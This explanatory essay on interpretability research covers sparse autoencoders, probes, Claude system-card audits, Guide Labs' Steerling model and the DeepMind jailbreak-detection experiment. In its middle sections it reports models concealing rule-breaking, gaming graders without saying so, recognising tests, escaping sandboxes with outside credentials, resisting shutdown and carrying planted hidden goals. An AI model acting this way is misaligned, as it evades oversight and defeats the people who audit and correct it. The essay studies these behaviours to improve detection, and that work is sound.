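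Anthropic used more internal methods on Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in April 2026 as its most capable model to date. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of part of the system card, the researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They used gradients to identify the features that mattered most to a given action. The features had names such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

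*Section 4a*, a summary of the card's alignment assessment, reports that when the model broke rules, features representing rule violation and concealment were regularly active, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. The model also occasionally reasoned internally about how a grader would score its work without writing this down. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* adds that Anthropic searched the model's activations for unspoken awareness that it was being tested, and studied whether suppressing this awareness changed its behaviour.

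These findings are good evidence that written reasoning is an incomplete record. They are weaker evidence of intent, because a feature named "concealment" might also be active when a model reads about concealment. The assessment found no coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic kept the model out of its own agentic tools for 24 hours of alignment testing, but it had planned this in advance and was not responding to something in the activations.

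Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic announced the newest release on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic tested the model on more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

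The new model's outputs also expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. As with Sonnet 4.5, some of the improvement could therefore come from the model recognising the test. Anthropic judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low, based on interpretability research, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing. Help Net Security does not attribute any particular finding to the interpretability work, so it is unclear how much that work contributed to the judgement.

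*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the concern that the models that judged Opus 4.8's behaviour might have agreed because of shared assumptions, since they came largely from the same family.

Nobody knows what an audit of a real model has missed, so researchers can measure this only on a model with a planted fault. In one exercise, a team fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. Google DeepMind counts extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs. Sam Marks, one of the exercise's organisers, later acknowledged that semantic search, which looks for text by its meaning, also worked well. An auditor with access to the training data might therefore not need to examine the model's internals to find a goal of this kind.

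### What an audit before release leaves out

If the bank used an audited model for its assistant, it would add a system prompt, lending policies and tools that the auditors had not seen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the company tested the model as an agent without the safeguards it adds in production. This is a sensible way to find the model's own weaknesses, but the results do not describe what a customer would experience.

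Sometimes the reply comes from another model. When Fable 5.2's safeguards block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic has the older Opus 4.8 answer it. Blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. An analysis of Fable's activations would reveal nothing about how those models produced their answers.

Model updates make audit results out of date, just as they make probes out of date. For example, the SAE for Mythos Preview is specific to one snapshot from the later stages of training.

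Rare behaviour is the hardest to test for before release. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation in a million. An audit of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including such a case, but a product with 10 million conversations a day would produce about ten. Steering can bring out behaviour that ordinary prompts seldom trigger, though researchers first have to guess what to look for.

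After an incident, a bank's engineers no longer have to guess. If the bank hosts its own model and has kept a full trace, they can rerun the disputed conversation and read any layer. They may not need internal methods. When Google DeepMind's researchers investigated models that appeared to resist being shut down, they tested their explanation by looking for the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the behaviour. Anyone with black-box access could repeat that test.

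### Building readable structure into a model

A developer can train a model whose outputs are easier to trace, rather than analyse a finished one. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs argue that the usual methods explain models "never trained to make the explanation itself a valid interface". A probe, for example, shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, is the one mentioned earlier that learned to handle missing words.

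The idea builds on concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts that people have named and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. A bottleneck model for loans might score an application for "unreliable payment" and "heavy borrowing", then add up the scores to reach a decision. Training such a model requires data labelled with concepts, and no suitable labels existed for the huge text collections used to train language models.

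To build a system called Atlas, Guide Labs collected hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a model to label passages with those concepts. Atlas labelled over a trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and academic prose.

Steerling's concept module sits between the last layer and the step that scores every possible next token. It writes the model's final list of numbers as a sum of concept directions e, weighted by their strengths c, plus a remainder r for whatever the named concepts do not capture. In simplified form, the score (logit) for a token y is then

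logit(y) = Σ cᵢ · (eᵢ·W(y)) + r·W(y)

where W(y) is the token's row in the output matrix. Suppose the token "declined" has a logit of 4.0, of which the concept "missed payments" contributes 3.0, "low income" 0.2 and the remainder 0.8. These figures are exact parts of the score, whereas a sampled Shapley value is an estimate. Setting the first concept to zero would lower the logit to 1.0, so developers can change the model's output by editing a concept, without retraining.

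Steerling can trace an output to concepts, words in the prompt and similar training data. This would help with faults that a deployer of an ordinary open model cannot investigate. For example, if Steerling kept giving a wrong rule about mortgages, its developer could find the concept involved, look up the related training documents and suppress the concept until someone corrected the data.

However, the formula covers only the last step. The layers below still compute the concept strengths opaquely, so the bank could learn that "low income" raised the score for a word but not why the model treated income as relevant. The explanation is also only as accurate as the automatic labels, and it explains little when the score comes mostly from the remainder.

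Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on 150 billion more with extra code and mathematics. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the concept module from the effect of less training. Their scaling experiments measure the module's effect better, because they compare models trained with and without it across a thousandfold range of computing budgets. Madsen and colleagues found a small, fixed offset in the scaling exponents and concluded that the performance lost to interpretability does not grow with model size. However, even a fixed difference in exponents can produce a widening gap, though the gap would widen slowly if the difference were very small.

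The module accounts for 4% of Steerling's parameters, and the team projects less than 1% for the largest models. Before the paper appeared, Google DeepMind had objected that nothing suggested such designs would become cheap enough for leading models. Such a small share would answer part of that objection, but nobody has trained a model with the module at that size, and a developer would have to train a new model rather than add the module to an existing one.

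Cynthia Rudin made a simpler proposal in 2019. For high-stakes decisions, as Orgad and colleagues summarise it, researchers should stop trying to explain opaque models after the fact and concentrate on models that people can understand in the first place. The bank could follow this advice for its credit decisions by using a table of points, but not for its assistant, because a table cannot hold a conversation. Steerling is also designed to be understandable from the start, but a reader can check only its final addition step, not the whole calculation as with a points table.

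### The experiment in which SAEs lost to probes

Most developers will keep using opaque models for some time, and researchers disagree about which methods for studying them deserve the effort. Much of the disagreement concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment testing whether SAEs were useful for a task that people outside interpretability cared about.

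They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including ones hidden behind jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's safeguards). They expected an SAE to help with unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a probe on raw activations can use thousands of numbers and might pick up accidental patterns in the training data. A probe limited to a few readable features should have to rely on the important ones.

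The team used Gemma 2 9B, an open model, and 4,046 training examples. The training data included four jailbreaks, and the test on unfamiliar data used two others and different prompt collections. To make the task harder, the team also placed harmful-sounding text inside harmless requests, such as counting its words. A detector that only recognised alarming vocabulary would flag these prompts by mistake.

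The linear probe on raw activations was almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. Probes that combined about 20 features did fit them, but lost more accuracy than the linear probe when the jailbreaks changed, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

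Another test helps explain why. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's approximation of the activations instead of the originals. This lowered the AUC by only about 0.002 on familiar data, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data, or 0.039 with the chat-trained SAE. The approximation had evidently lost information the probe needed. It is also possible that the model represents "harmful intent" as a blend of many concepts rather than a single one, in which case even a very good SAE might have no small set of features for it.

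The SAE did help the team check the data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, and one of the features that best separated them from the harmful prompts responded to question marks. The team removed such differences before the final comparison. This probably helped the linear probe too, so the published results understate the SAE's contribution. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could also detect such accidental patterns, though it did not rule out that SAEs help with other tasks.

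Smith and colleagues reduced their work on SAEs because of this experiment and similarly disappointing results elsewhere, including in attempts to remove knowledge from models and to steer them. They did not call SAEs useless, and the later deployment at Rakuten shows that SAE probes can outperform other methods in some conditions.

### Whether the experiment tested the right thing

Marks objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, which is not what SAEs are for. Even if an SAE split activations into perfectly clear concepts, he argued, a classifier limited to a few of them might not cope better with unfamiliar data. He thought the result was valuable but no more a failure of SAEs than of interpretability in general.

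Marks thinks a fair test would let people use their understanding of the features. His example is a classifier that predicts professions from biographies and relies partly on gender. A person can read the names of the features the classifier uses and switch off the ones that represent gender, without any examples labelled by gender. The bank might do the same with a fraud detector that had learned to rely on the customer's language. Marks conceded that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, which made the original success less impressive.

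A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision rested on many results, not just this one. The team member argued that if SAEs found the right concepts, they should at least have come close to the linear probe on a task as important as detecting harmful intent. Another participant doubted that companies would often be unable to collect the labelled data that Marks's approach does not need.

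Marks is right about the logic of the experiment. The DeepMind team tested the SAE on a concept that people had already defined and labelled, and a probe is close to the ideal tool for that. An SAE is more useful when nobody knows what to label, as with the question marks. But a company that wants to detect a known kind of attack is in the same position as the team, so the result still applies to that task.

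Marks also pointed out that a probe used only as a classifier is not really interpretability, since nobody learns anything about the model from it. By that standard, most probes now running in products are just detectors that take activations as input.

### Judging research by its results

At the end of 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole neural networks. It now starts with a practical goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests, and measures progress towards it with a proxy task, an objective test on today's models. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the chain of thought, and use more elaborate ones only if these fail.

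The team blamed its slow progress with SAEs on the lack of such tests. For much of 2024 it had tried to reduce the error with which SAEs approximate activations. The error fell, but nobody knew how low it had to be for an SAE to be useful. The work on Sonnet 4.5 supports the new approach, because a direction from two prompts worked and SAEs did no better, despite years of effort on them. However, this is a single case, and a badly chosen proxy task could mislead the team. A lie detector that recognises only open admissions such as "I should lie now" would do very well on such a task and miss real deception.

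In May 2026 Orgad and colleagues proposed a broader standard. They call interpretability work actionable if its findings change decisions people make outside interpretability. They grade work on how precisely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. The table applies their criteria to the bank.

| Criterion | A test at the bank |
|---|---|
| Better than simple alternatives | Compare a takeover probe with a prompted or fine-tuned model |
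| Faithfulness | Suppress the component blamed for a false reason and see whether the reason disappears |
| Generalisation | Repeat the finding on new prompts and the next model version |
| Specificity | Check that replies on other subjects stay the same |
| Help with the task | Measure whether analysts lose less money |
| Understandability | Ask call-centre staff what an explanation means |
| Reliability | Run the explanation again and see whether it changes |

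The first criterion addresses the habit of comparing interpretability methods only with one another. Orgad and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, in which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. They also cite a study of citations, which found that other researchers mostly borrow concepts from interpretability papers and seldom credit those papers with changes to training or design.

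Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% were considered insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. This figure is of limited use for estimating the share in the field as a whole, which could be much higher because the workshop asked for actionable work.

Their positive examples show that the standard is achievable. One team traced a robot's behaviour to individual training demonstrations, discarded the harmful ones and got state-of-the-art results with a third of the data. But these are selected successes in a position paper, and they do not show how often such work succeeds. Orgad and colleagues also place Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude among the best-validated examples. This is debatable under their own definition, because the audit changed how people interpreted a test but the release went ahead.

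### The case for curiosity and complete understanding

Defenders of exploratory research reply that nobody can predict which findings will become useful. David Bau made this argument in a 2025 essay, *In Defense of Curiosity*, which Orgad and colleagues cite. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of asking Newton or Darwin, before they had developed their theories, to predict how those theories would change the world.

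*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that practical tests determine which research continues. Interpretability requires substantial preparation, such as training an SAE, while the rival methods do not. If researchers judge both by the same measure, they will keep whatever improves it and drop work that improves understanding.

The field's history gives some support to this view. In 2021 and 2022, researchers described induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. According to Orgad and colleagues, this finding directly influenced the 2024 design of Mamba, a different kind of language model. Basic work in 2021 on how MLP layers store facts also led to methods for editing those facts.

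The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Orgad and colleagues regard exploratory work as necessary, and the DeepMind team allows it but suggests limiting it to two weeks before researchers look for a test. That test can be a prediction about the model's behaviour, even one with no obvious practical use. The study of induction heads could have passed such a test long before anyone built Mamba. The two sides still disagree about what should happen to a promising idea that cannot yet pass any test.

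Complete reverse-engineering has a separate justification, because some safety claims are about what a model lacks. Orgad and colleagues ask whether anyone can credibly say that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. Probes detect only what someone has labelled and audits cover only the cases someone has tried, whereas a full account of the model's concepts and computations would not have these gaps.

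The DeepMind team considers such an account far out of reach. SAEs leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing. When researchers switch off one component of a model, others take over part of its work, so the component seems less important than it was. Agents also produce long chains of reasoning and tool calls that need explaining. Wiblin's summary of a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the team, describes a more modest aim of detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time.

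Madsen and colleagues offer the most optimistic recent evidence on the other side. Their larger models predicted concepts more accurately, relied more on them and less on the remainder, and separated known from unknown information more clearly. If this trend continued, the largest models would be easier to interpret than small ones. However, the results apply only to models trained with labelled concepts and to measures the team chose itself, so they are not evidence that ordinary models such as Claude or Gemini become more interpretable with size.

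How well developers need to understand a model depends on the claim they want to support. A method that detects 90% of concepts 90% of the time would detect a given concept in about 81% of cases, if the misses were spread evenly. A bank could use a fraud detector with that detection rate because it eventually learns of many of the thefts it missed and can adjust. A developer trying to rule out a hidden goal would not get that feedback, and the method might never find the concept the developer needed.
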